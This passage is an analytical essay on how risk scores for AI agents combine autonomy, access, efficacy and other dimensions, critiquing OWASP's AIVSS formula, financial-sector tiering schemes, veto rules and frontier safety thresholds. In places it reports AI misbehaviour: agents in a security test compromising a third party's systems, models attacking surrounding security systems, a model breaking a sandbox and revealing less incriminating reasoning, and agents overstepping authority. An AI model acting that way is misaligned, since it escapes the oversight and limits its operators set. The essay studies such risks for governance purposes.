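Engineers have long multiplied ratings that lack a true zero. In a common form of failure analysis, they rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get a *risk priority number*. A failure rated (10,1,5) scores 50 and ranks just above one rated (4,4,3), which scores 48. If the scales ran from 0 to 9 instead, the order would reverse, with the first scoring 0 and the second 18. Many different combinations of ratings also share a score. The 1,000 possible combinations give only 120 different products, and a very severe failure rated (10,2,3) ties with a mild one rated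 (3,4,5).

A *risk matrix* is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Many matrices apply a formula, though they often look less arbitrary than one. Suppose a matrix has five probability bands, each 20 percentage points wide, and five loss bands, each £20 million wide, and each cell's score is the product of its two band numbers. A 21% chance of losing £21 million falls in the second band on both sides and scores 4. A 19% chance of losing £59 million falls in the first probability band and the third loss band and scores 3. The expected losses are about £4.4 million and £11.2 million, so the matrix ranks the smaller one higher. Narrower bands would help, but the matrix would still rank some pairs near the band edges in the wrong order.

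Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grid is a matrix of this kind. In a "mediated" environment, the agent affects the real world only through people.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If we number the last three rows and the columns from 1 to 3, every level in those rows is the row number plus the column number minus 1, so the matrix is additive except for its top row. That row is all zeros because an agent that can't affect its environment has no efficacy, however important that environment is.

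The column for simulated environments doesn't follow the same logic. Comprehensive control of a simulation is E.3, the same level as constrained impact in the physical world, so a program that controls everything in a video game could get the same level as a robot vacuum cleaner. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe simulated environments as bounded and often resettable, which suggests that even complete control of one should do little harm. The top row also has a gap. A system that only observes may have no direct effect on its environment, but it still poses a risk because it can collect private information for someone else to misuse.

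Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix only as initial guidance. They accept that the weights of the three environments may need to change and that the matrix might need further dimensions, such as speed, scale and reversibility. They also suggest measuring impact by *empowerment*, an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, with observation-only agents close to 0, constrained agents below 0.33 and comprehensive agents at 0.67 or above. Because this scale has a true zero, multiplying by an empowerment score would make sense. But the score measures control rather than harm, so someone would still have to decide how much each environment matters.

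### A security score that uses all three forms

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a formula for scoring security flaws in AI agents. Huang (2026) announced the current version on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10.

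The CVSS score avoids the choice between adding and multiplying because it relies on experts' judgments of whole combinations of a flaw's characteristics. As OWASP explains in the earlier version 0.5 of its own system, an assessor answers questions such as how an attacker could reach the flaw and what damage would follow. The calculator sorts the possible combinations of answers into groups, and experts have given each group a score. If the flaw is less severe than the worst case in its group, the calculator lowers the score a little.

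In the *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks* (version 0.8), OWASP then adjusts the CVSS score in three steps:

1. An assessor rates the agent 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full) on ten factors and adds the ratings to get F. The factors are autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory across sessions, changes of identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification.
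2. The assessor calculates an uplift from the CVSS score B: (10 − B) × F/10 × T. The threat multiplier T is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it and 0.5 if no exploit is known.
3. The final score is (B + uplift) × M, rounded to one decimal place. M is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

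When T and M are both 1, the score is B + (10 − B) × F/10. Writing b for B/10 and f for F/10, and dividing the score by 10, gives

b + (1 − b)f = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f).

This is the independent-routes form. The ten factors inside f add up, and M multiplies everything, so the complete formula uses all three forms.

The formula's structure doesn't match OWASP's reason for it. OWASP calls agency a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, such as a database flaw that becomes catastrophic when an agent can read the data and email it to a competitor. This example describes a chain, since the agent needs the flaw to get the data. The formula also adds most to the mildest flaws, whereas multiplying severity would add most to the worst ones. Three of OWASP's worked examples show this, all with the same factor total, T = 0.97 and M = 1.

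| Example | CVSS score | Factor total | Uplift | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating an agent's goals | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 (High) |
| Missing activity logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 (High) |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 (Critical) |

On a scale that stops at 10, the scores of severe flaws have less room to rise, so their smaller uplift is partly unavoidable. But the formula also gives a positive score when there is no flaw. If a firm completely fixed the goal-manipulation flaw, B would fall from 2.1 to 0, and the formula would still give 10 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 6.3. That score might be right for an agent that can do harm without any technical flaw, but it would measure the agent's risk rather than the flaw's severity. OWASP partly accepts this reading. It advises firms that see a large uplift on a mild flaw to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory,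 because a patch alone would lower the score only a little.

Adding the ten factors causes a different problem, because many partial scores can outweigh full scores for autonomy and tool access. Two agents might have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 5.0 and T and M both 1. The first agent has full autonomy in production systems and broad, high-authority tools, but scores zero on the other eight factors. Its F is 2, so its score is 5 + 5 × 0.2 = 6.0 (Medium). The second agent has a partial score on all ten factors. It acts by itself only in non-critical or test settings, and its tools are tightly limited. Its F is 5, so its score is 5 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.5 (High).

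Logs mostly help after the harm is done, and a predictable agent with a flaw can do the same damage every time. Predictability and full logging are therefore weak reasons to give the first agent a lower score, even though these features and the absence of natural-language instructions make it much like a conventional industrial controller. More importantly, the sum gives one point for autonomy alone and one point for tools alone, although many attacks need both.

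Which agent scores higher also depends on the number assigned to "partial". If it were 0.2 instead of 0.5, both agents would score 6.0, and below 0.2 the first agent would score higher. OWASP sensibly tells users not to average scores from different findings, because the scores are ordinal and their average would have no meaningful interpretation. But the ten factor ratings are ordinal too, and the formula adds them to calculate each score, so the same objection applies to that calculation.

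The multiplier for safeguards has an equally large effect. No score can exceed 10 before that step, so a flaw with partial safeguards can score at most 8.3, which is below Critical. With strong safeguards the maximum is 6.7, which is Medium. Even a safeguard that blocks every harmful action cuts the score by only a third, whereas breaking a link in a chain would cut it to zero. OWASP justifies the minimum multiplier of 0.67 by arguing that no safeguard can remove all the risk from an unpredictable agent, but calls the number provisional.

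Averaging worked worse because it could lower the score of a severe flaw. In version 0.5, OWASP added the CVSS score to the factor total, halved the result and multiplied it by T. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 in software with no agentic factors fell to 4.5 with T at 1, or 4.4 with the default of 0.97. The score could fall even for a highly agentic system. OWASP's example of an agent that misuses its tools had a CVSS score of 9.4 and a factor total of 8.5, and came out at 8.7. OWASP defended the average as simple and transparent, and as giving equal weight to the flaw and its context. But equal weight let a low score on one offset a high score on the other, which makes no sense if agency can only make a flaw worse. In version 0.8, the same example scores 9.9, and agency can't take a score below the CVSS score.

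The new formula instead brings the scores closer together. The ten worked examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 on CVSS but from 7.1 to 10.0 on the final score, and seven of them are Critical. Those seven include an attack that makes a water-treatment agent shut off a city's supply (9.2) and a deepfake used to extort money from a chief executive (9.3). OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent, so a security team that could fix only one of these would have to choose on other grounds. The project is also working on decision trees, which would assign priorities to combinations of answers without adding them up.

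### Counting access and autonomy twice

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents at banks and other financial institutions. It multiplies two factors and adds a third:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

I is the greatest harm that an incorrect or manipulated output could cause, rated from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, rated from 1 if a human approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the total score for the agent's tools. Each tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, and each that takes an irreversible action, such as a wire transfer, adds 5. T is capped at 20, so the highest possible R is 38. Agents with an R of at least 28.5 go in Tier 1, those with at least 15.2 in Tier 2 and the rest in Tier 3.

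Multiplying harm by autonomy is a reasonable way to model cases where a bad output does damage only if nobody stops it. But the definitions overlap. The benchmark for an I of 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation, which already includes high autonomy and broad access. The formula then multiplies by autonomy and adds access, so it counts both twice. An assessor who follows the benchmark also can't give an I of 10 to an agent whose every action needs approval.

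Autonomy also has no true zero on a scale from 1 to 5. In the simulated inventory of 17 agents, an agent that calculates exposure to trading partners (I = 8, A = 3, T = 9.5) scores 18.2, and an agent that standardises market data (I = 6, A = 4, T = 9) scores 18.0. Numbering the autonomy levels from 0 to 4 instead would reverse their order, with scores of 13.4 and 14.4.

The upper limit on T keeps an agent from getting a high score just because it has many tools. One simulated agent indexes documents and has 60 read-only tools but little autonomy or impact. A formula that added the tools to I × A would give it 32, a higher score than three of the agents in Tier 2 would get. With the limit and the weights, its R is 9.2, which puts it in Tier 3. However, T doesn't distinguish between agents that have reached the limit. For example, four tools for irreversible transactions and forty tools for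 reading internal data both give a T of 20.

The breadth of an agent's tools can raise its tier, although Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that it never can. Their argument shows only that tools, which add at most 8 points, cannot lift an agent from near zero to Tier 2. An agent with an impact score (I) of 7 and an autonomy score (A) of 3 already has 12.6 points. Fourteen read-only internal tools add 2.8, which takes it to 15.4 and into Tier 2. Three agents in the simulated inventory have exactly this impact and autonomy, and all three are in Tier 2 only because of their tools.

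Low autonomy has an even stronger effect. If a human approves every action, A is 1 and R can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 8 = 14, so the agent is always in Tier 3. It needs only checks on the distribution of its outputs, while Tier 1 agents must pass tests with adversarial instructions. An agent that prepares wire transfers for a clerk to approve would get the lightest tests, even if the clerk approved everything without reading it.

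Narayanan and Nagaraj block an agent if any agent it depends on has failed its tests or been blocked. They calculate a second score that adds 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one, but they use it only to report severity, so the choice of 15 and 5 can't affect which agents run. On this score, an agent that sends alerts about trading limits rises from 16.4 to 36.4, above the 35.2 of the trading agent whose failure caused the problem.

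### What experiments have tested

An experiment that varies autonomy, capability and access separately and measures the harm from each combination could settle some of these disputes, but none seems to have been published. It is feasible because, as Feng and colleagues argue, a developer can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. Researchers could test a strong and a weak model, each with and without human approval and with read-only or write access, which makes eight combinations.

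*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) varies access alone. A model gets the same instructions and safety policies for transferring funds in two conditions, but has working tools in only one. This isolates the effect of tools on the model's behaviour, although completed transfers are zero by design when the model has no tools. Because only access varies, the comparison can't show whether the effect of access depends on autonomy.

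*The Missing Boundary* (2026) has a design closer to what a risk formula needs. It tests all eight combinations of three factors: pressure to meet a goal, the loss of earlier restrictions when a summary replaces the agent's working context, and the presence of a tool that lets the agent overstep its authority. A safe way to finish the task is always available. The third factor is a form of access, but neither of the others is autonomy or capability. Comparing all eight combinations can still show whether pressure matters more when the tool is present, which changing one factor at a time can't show.

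*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates incidents with five models and changes one element at a time. It counts an element as a cause only if changing it alone lowers the rate of harm. All five models caused less harm when a note stating the hazard and its consequence followed each tool output than when a neutral note did. Yet in 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard. Having this information was therefore not always enough to prevent harm, and the timing and wording of a warning may matter as much as access does.

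The one-at-a-time method works well for chains, because breaking any link prevents all the harm. Each link in a three-link chain therefore has an effect of 100%, and the effects add up to 300%. The method can miss independent routes to harm. If an agent could delete a database through either of two tools and would use whichever was available, removing one tool would change nothing, so neither would count as a cause. A risk manager couldn't use the results directly as weights in a sum in either case.

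Real incidents provide some evidence against scoring low autonomy as zero. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and finds every kind at both of the autonomy levels it compares. Autonomy was associated with the form of a failure, how far it spread and whether anyone could undo it. A formula in which autonomy increases the size of a loss fits these findings better than one in which low autonomy prevents the loss. Estimating the size of that increase from incident counts would require knowing how many agents ran at each level.

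An experiment would also need many sessions. In the earlier example, adding predicts harm in 6% of sessions with high autonomy and broad access, and multiplying predicts 12%. In 40 sessions, that means two or three harmful sessions versus about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The independent-routes formula predicts 5.9%, so distinguishing it from adding at rates this low would take a huge experiment. That difference would hardly matter to a risk manager, but the difference between 6% and 12% could double an insurance premium.

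## When one extreme dimension should decide

Sums, averages and products are *compensatory rules*, under which a low level on one dimension can offset a high level on another. Under a *veto rule*, one dimension reaching a set level decides the class, whatever the levels of the others.

The argument for veto rules is that some levels on a single dimension are enough to make a system seriously dangerous, and that a compensatory score can still put such a system below the threshold for strict duties. If both premises are true, the score misclassifies the system.

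Existing formulas confirm the second premise. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) scores "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, and a weighted sum turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 10. Anything below 4 counts as benign. A skill with the highest rating for blast radius (how far the damage could spread) and zeros elsewhere scores 2 × 3 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 2.2. One with the highest ratings for both irreversible actions and sensitive data scores about 3.3, so it also counts as benign. The paper gives these last two dimensions less weight on the grounds that they make an attack worse but aren't attacks by themselves. If that is right, as it may well be, the first premise is false for those two dimensions.

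### Is one dimension ever enough?

Extreme goal complexity isn't enough to make a system dangerous if the system can't affect anything that matters. AlphaGo, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level, has the profile (3,1,2,1). Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo's goal complexity at only 2 because it pursues one goal, winning. Even if that rating were 5, AlphaGo would still only be placing stones on a simulated board.

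The research adviser (1,1,5,5) is harder to dismiss, even though it can do harm only through a reader. If a reader with a laboratory asks how to make a pathogen more contagious, the harm could be enormous. The adviser's abilities are therefore enough to make it dangerous once somebody reads and uses its answers, as people do with nearly every deployed system.

The risk from full autonomy depends even more on the other dimensions. People accept a thermostat controlling a boiler unsupervised because the worst it can do is overheat a house or let the pipes freeze. The power-grid controller (5,5,1,1) has a goal almost as simple, but it can black out a region. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give critical infrastructure controllers as an example of the highest efficacy level, which they think calls for the most rigorous oversight.

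Efficacy comes closest to being enough on its own. If an operator had to dictate every switching operation, the controller would have an autonomy of 0, but a careless or malicious operator could still use it to cause a blackout. Efficacy comes this close partly by definition, because its levels already include how much the environment matters to people.

A veto can be flat or conditional. A flat veto imposes strict duties on any system at autonomy level 5, while a conditional veto does so only if efficacy is also at least 4. The thermostat's efficacy is E.3 (constrained impact in a physical environment), so the flat veto applies to it and the conditional one doesn't. Both apply to the grid controller. The conditional veto is still not compensatory in the usual sense, because once a system meets both thresholds, low generality or simple goals can't move it out of the top class.

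### Full autonomy as a veto

Mitchell and colleagues come close to a flat veto on full autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make an exception for systems that are contained, limited and robustly aligned. A game-playing program that runs unsupervised in a sealed simulation could meet all three conditions.

The two positions may be closer in practice than they look. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about agents that write and run their own code. Those agents don't have limited capabilities, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's exception wouldn't cover them either.

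The remaining disagreement is about exceptions, and I think it depends on whether anyone can check that the conditions hold. Robust alignment isn't one of the four dimensions, so no formula that uses only the profile can apply the exception. Containment can also fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of a third party, the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone who had rated those agents' efficacy by the environment they were supposed to stay in would have rated it too low. A flat veto avoids this problem but forbids some harmless systems. That tradeoff seems good for agents capable of breaking out, but poor for a program that can only play Go.

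### From the average to the maximum

A scorer who doesn't want to choose between averaging and a veto can use the *generalized mean*. For levels x₁ to xₙ and an exponent p, it is

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. A higher p gives the highest levels more influence, and the result approaches the maximum as p grows. As p falls, the lowest levels gain influence, and the result approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0 and the minimum as p becomes very negative.

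| Exponent p | Grid controller (5,5,1,1) | Office assistant (3,3,3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| −1 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 4.67 | 3.00 |
| ∞ (maximum) | 5.00 | 3.00 |

The assistant always scores 3 because its levels are all equal. The controller ranks higher whenever p is above 1, and it crosses a threshold of 4 when p is about 3.1.

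Choosing the exponent p in a generalized mean means choosing the gaps between levels, which the definitions of the levels don't specify. For any positive p, ranking systems by the generalized mean gives the same order as raising each level to the power p and taking the ordinary average. With p at 2, the levels 1 to 5 become 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25.

A finite exponent also lets extra dimensions dilute an extreme one. Suppose a system scores 5 on one dimension and 1 on all the others, and the threshold is 4. The system reaches the threshold only if p is at least 6.2 with four dimensions, or at least 11.1 with twelve. For any finite exponent, someone could bring the system below the threshold by adding enough dimensions on which it scores 1. The maximum doesn't have this weakness, so someone who accepts the first premise for a dimension should write the veto directly.

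### Twelve dimensions with a veto each

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, do this for companies that build their own agents. An assessor scores an agent as 1 (Low), 2 (Medium) or 3 (High) on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, blast radius, reversibility, memory and the sensitivity of its data. The assessor also picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The tiers then follow these rules:

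- **Tier 3 (high risk):** any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5.
- **Tier 2 (medium risk):** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also lift a borderline agent into this tier.
- **Tier 1 (low risk):** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the average cannot help to separate the low tier from the medium one, although that is their stated reason for including it. If every dimension scores 1, the average is exactly 1, so the second condition for Tier 1 adds nothing to the first. If the average is 1.5 or more, at least one dimension must score 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3. Apart from the separate autonomy level, only the highest score determines the tier.

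They illustrate the framework with seven typical agents.

| Type of agent | Dimensions scored High | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 4 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Tool-using | 2 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Physical (such as a self-driving car) | 4 | 1.92 | 3 |
| Decision support | 1 | 1.42 | 3 |
| Transaction | 0 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 0 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | 0 | 1.17 | 2 |

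The decision support system is their example of why averages mislead. It only gives advice, but it scores 3 for data sensitivity because it may use clinical or financial records. Its average is 1.42, so a threshold of 1.5 would keep it out of the top tier. But a threshold of 1.4 would put the same four agents in the top tier as the veto does. A better example would be an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s. Its average is 1.17, the same as the knowledge assistant's, so no threshold on the average could separate the two.

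The transaction agent shows how much a veto rule depends on each rating. Liu and colleagues say it executes purchases and payments, and their rubric gives a 3 to any agent with full authority to execute transactions, but they give it a 1 for authority to act. Changing that rating to 3 would raise the agent's average only from 1.25 to 1.42 but would move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

No example reaches Tier 1. Liu and colleagues expect autocomplete tools to belong there, yet their own example lands in Tier 2 because it remembers the current session and may see confidential code. Of the 531,441 possible sets of twelve scores, just one qualifies for Tier 1, while about 99% contain at least one 3. (Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, so this doesn't mean that 99% of agents would be in Tier 3.)

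A more basic problem is that the first premise has to hold for all twelve dimensions. Under the rubric, anything public-facing scores 3 for blast radius, and anything with long-term memory scores 3 for persistence. A museum chatbot that can only give opening hours would then belong in the top tier, as would a private note-taking assistant that stores last month's notes. Both would face controls such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting.

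Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the framework is too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which they say improved clinical efficiency despite its high-risk features. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards that help a product last. This is a good reason to tell developers about the museum chatbot's public exposure, but little reason to give the chatbot the same controls as a self-driving car.

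### How quickly the top tier fills up

Each extra veto gives a system another way into the top tier. If each of twelve dimensions is High in 10% of systems, and the dimensions are independent, the share of systems with at least one High is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

To keep the top tier to 10% of systems, each dimension could be High in only about 0.9% of them. ARC also gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so on the same assumptions, about 98% of groups of three would be in the top tier.

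In practice, High ratings tend to cluster in the same systems, which makes the top tier smaller than it would be if the dimensions were independent. If High ratings always occurred together, the top tier would hold only 10% of systems. Rating errors make it larger. If assessors wrongly give a harmless system a High 2% of the time on each dimension, about 22% of harmless systems end up in the top tier.

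A safety team that can review a fifth of its agents learns little from a tier that contains most of them. Requiring two High scores would cut the 72% to 34%, but one extreme score would no longer be enough. I prefer to keep the veto and apply it to fewer dimensions. Vetoes on three dimensions would put 27% of systems in the top tier, and the other nine dimensions could still help decide which of those to review first.

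The downside of letting one dimension decide also depends on what happens to agents in the strictest tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj keep the tier separate from the decision to block an agent, because otherwise no agent in the strictest tier could run. Their score also gives a pair of dimensions something like a veto. An agent with the highest impact and the highest autonomy reaches the strictest tier whatever tools it has, while agents with any other combination of the two reach it only if their tools add enough to the score.

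### What a weighted sum lets through

Rules with too few vetoes have the opposite problem. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose an Agentic Risk Score for financial firms, a weighted sum of four dimensions each scored from 1 to 3: autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how often the system's decision policy changes. Each firm picks its own weights, which add up to 1. A provisional threshold of 2.5 triggers mandatory engineering controls, such as a kill-switch and monitoring for changes in behaviour.

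With equal weights, the four scores must add up to at least 10 out of 12, an average of 2.5, to reach the threshold. A system that scores 3 on one dimension and 2 on the rest averages only 2.25. Of the 65 possible profiles with at least one 3, 50 fall below the threshold.

Aldridge and Krawciw score several systems but don't calculate totals. Equal weights give these results:

| System | Autonomy | Reversibility | Blast radius | Policy change | Total score |
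|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent that learns while it trades | 3 | 2–3 | 2 | 3 | 2.50–2.75 |
| Payments fraud agent | 3 | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2.00–2.50 |
| News-trading strategy | 1–2 | 2 | 2–3 | 2 | 1.75–2.25 |
| Situational Awareness (hedge fund) | 1 | 2–3 | 3 | 1 | 1.75–2.00 |

Aldridge and Krawciw include the fund Situational Awareness to test their framework, although it isn't an AI agent, since human managers chose its investments. The fund had borrowed heavily to bet on AI infrastructure, and after prices fell in July 2026 its assets reportedly shrank from $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks. It has the highest blast radius in the table, but the lowest possible scores for autonomy and policy change pull its total well below the threshold. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a score built only from autonomy and policy change would make the fund look safer than it was.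 Adding the other two dimensions with equal weights still makes it look too safe.

The news-trading strategy uses a language model to turn news articles into trading signals. Aldridge and Krawciw claim that it would need mandatory controls under any weighting that gives "material weight" to blast radius or dependence on outside vendors. But vendor dependence isn't one of the four dimensions, and blast radius would need at least half the total weight. Even then, the strategy would reach 2.5 only if its blast radius were 3 and its autonomy 2.

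The payments agent has a different problem: its reversibility score runs in the opposite direction from the hedge fund's. The agent scores 1 because the harm from wrongly declining a payment can't be undone, whereas the hedge fund scores 2 to 3 because its losses were hard to reverse. If a high score means hard to reverse, the payments agent should get a 3, which would put its total between 2.5 and 3.0 and always trigger the controls. A veto on reversibility wouldn't have prevented this mistake because it would depend on the same rating.

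### Reporting how concentrated the risk is

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) keeps the weighted average but reports a second number beside it. The framework scores each of an agent's actions separately, assigning it a risk between 0 and 1 on every dimension in every relevant context. The weighted average of these risks is converted to a score from 0 to 100. The second number, the *concentration coefficient*, is 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the risks. It also ranges from 0 to 100, and it is 0 when all the risks are equal.

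Imagine two actions rated on ten equally weighted dimensions in a single context. The first has a risk of 0.1 on every dimension. The second has a risk of 1 on one dimension and 0 on the other nine. Both score 10 out of 100, but the first has a concentration of 0 and the second 60. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend little or no action in the first case and a targeted review of the outliers in the second.

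Their sample thresholds don't follow this advice. Any action that scores below 30 gets automatic approval, so both actions go ahead. AURA can also send an action to a person when its risks vary widely, and users can write veto rules that escalate an action because of a single dimension. Without a veto rule, the concentration coefficient shows that something is wrong with the average but doesn't change the decision. It also doesn't show which dimension is extreme, or even whether the extreme is high or low. An action with nine risks of 1 and one risk of 0 also has a concentration of 60.

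### Separate triggers for separate dangers

A veto works better when its duties address the danger that triggered it. A veto on blast radius would have flagged the leveraged hedge fund, but some of the duties it triggered would have been wrong for the case. One of the engineering controls is a kill-switch that depends on a model's confidence, and there was no model. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that the fund needed a schedule, fixed in advance, for reducing its borrowing as losses grew.

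Frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, can do this by giving each kind of danger its own threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
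- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Either condition is enough, but each requires both great skill and the ability to work without human guidance, so the trigger is a conditional veto. A model that found the same flaws only with an expert guiding every step wouldn't meet the first condition.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. On 1 September it made Astra the first model to receive that designation. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also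 broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on many safety measures. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a hard task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A compensatory score could have let these results offset the cyber result. The designation depends only on the two conditions, so Astra stayed at Critical.

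I think evidence of capability and evidence of good behaviour should be treated differently, because one working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a run of good behaviour doesn't prove that the model will always behave well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes good behaviour harder to confirm.

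The safety results did matter for a separate decision, whether OpenAI could release the model. The designation brought duties aimed at cyber harm, including encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation, monitoring of all internal work in which Astra used tools, and alignment tests that it had to pass before internal use. OpenAI then judged that the safeguards were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on its advanced cyber abilities. OWASP's formula multiplies the risk score by a factor for safeguards, whereas keeping the two decisions separate lets a reader see both how dangerous the capability is and how much the release depends on the safeguards working. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, judged whether Astra had met them and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient, so neither judgment was independent.

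Separate triggers can also miss danger that is spread across domains. A model just below the threshold in every domain sets off none of them, even if its abilities are more dangerous in combination. ARC has the same gap, since an agent with twelve Medium scores is in Tier 2 with an average of 2.0, while an agent with one High and eleven Lows is in Tier 3 with an average of 1.17. A rule could cover both cases by putting a system in the top tier if it triggers a veto or has a high enough average. ARC, which doesn't currently use the average to assign tiers, could also place agents in Tier 3 if they average at least, say, 1.9.

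## Choosing weights and building an index

Adding up the dimensions of agency requires choosing how much each one counts. Statisticians face the same problem when they rank countries by competitiveness or human development. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes their methods in detail. Five of its ten steps matter most for an agency index: defining the concept, selecting indicators, normalising them, weighting and aggregating them, and testing how sensitive the result is to these choices.

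### Before the weights

Anyone building an agency index has to decide whether it measures agency, danger or the amount of supervision a system needs. These differ for the research adviser (1,1,5,5), which has little autonomy but could still give dangerous advice. The decision also determines what belongs in the index. The OECD warns against mixing inputs with outputs, such as adding research spending to the number of new products in an innovation index. An agency index that combined an agent's tools with its past accidents would make the same mistake, and nobody could use it to test whether more tools lead to more accidents.

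Selecting indicators is harder when some of the data are missing. High-income households are less likely to report their income, and no statistical test can detect this kind of gap. Similarly, an AI developer whose agent does badly on a safety test may prefer not to publish the result. If the index fills the gap with the average of the published results, that developer gets a better score than it deserves.

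Normalising puts the indicators on a common scale. A popular method, *min-max*, subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose three agents can work unaided for 1, 2 and 5 hours. The two-hour agent scores (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.25. If another firm launches an agent that can work for 41 hours, the two-hour agent's score falls to (2 − 1) ÷ (41 − 1) = 0.025, although the agent itself hasn't changed. This might be acceptable in a yearly ranking. In a law, a competitor's launch could exempt a product from legal duties, so a legal index needs a fixed minimum and maximum.

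### Weight and influence

A dimension's *nominal weight* is the number assigned to it in the formula. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows that this number can be a poor guide to how much the dimension influences the index, though people tend to read it as the dimension's importance.

One reason is that some dimensions vary more than others. The five imaginary agents below have equal weights for autonomy and generality.

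| Agent | Autonomy | Generality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| T | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |

Autonomy has a variance of 2 and generality a variance of 0.16, and the two are uncorrelated. Autonomy therefore accounts for 2 ÷ 2.16, or about 93%, of the variation in the averages, and generality for 7%. (Variances assume equal gaps between levels, as averages do.)

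Correlation has a similar effect. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, after adjusting all three to have the same variance. Teaching and administration have a correlation of ρ with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation between the index and each component is then

publications: 1/(3 + 2ρ); teaching or administration: (1 + ρ)²/(3 + 2ρ).

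If ρ is 0.7, these come to 0.227 and 0.657. Teaching has almost three times the influence of publications, despite having the same weight.

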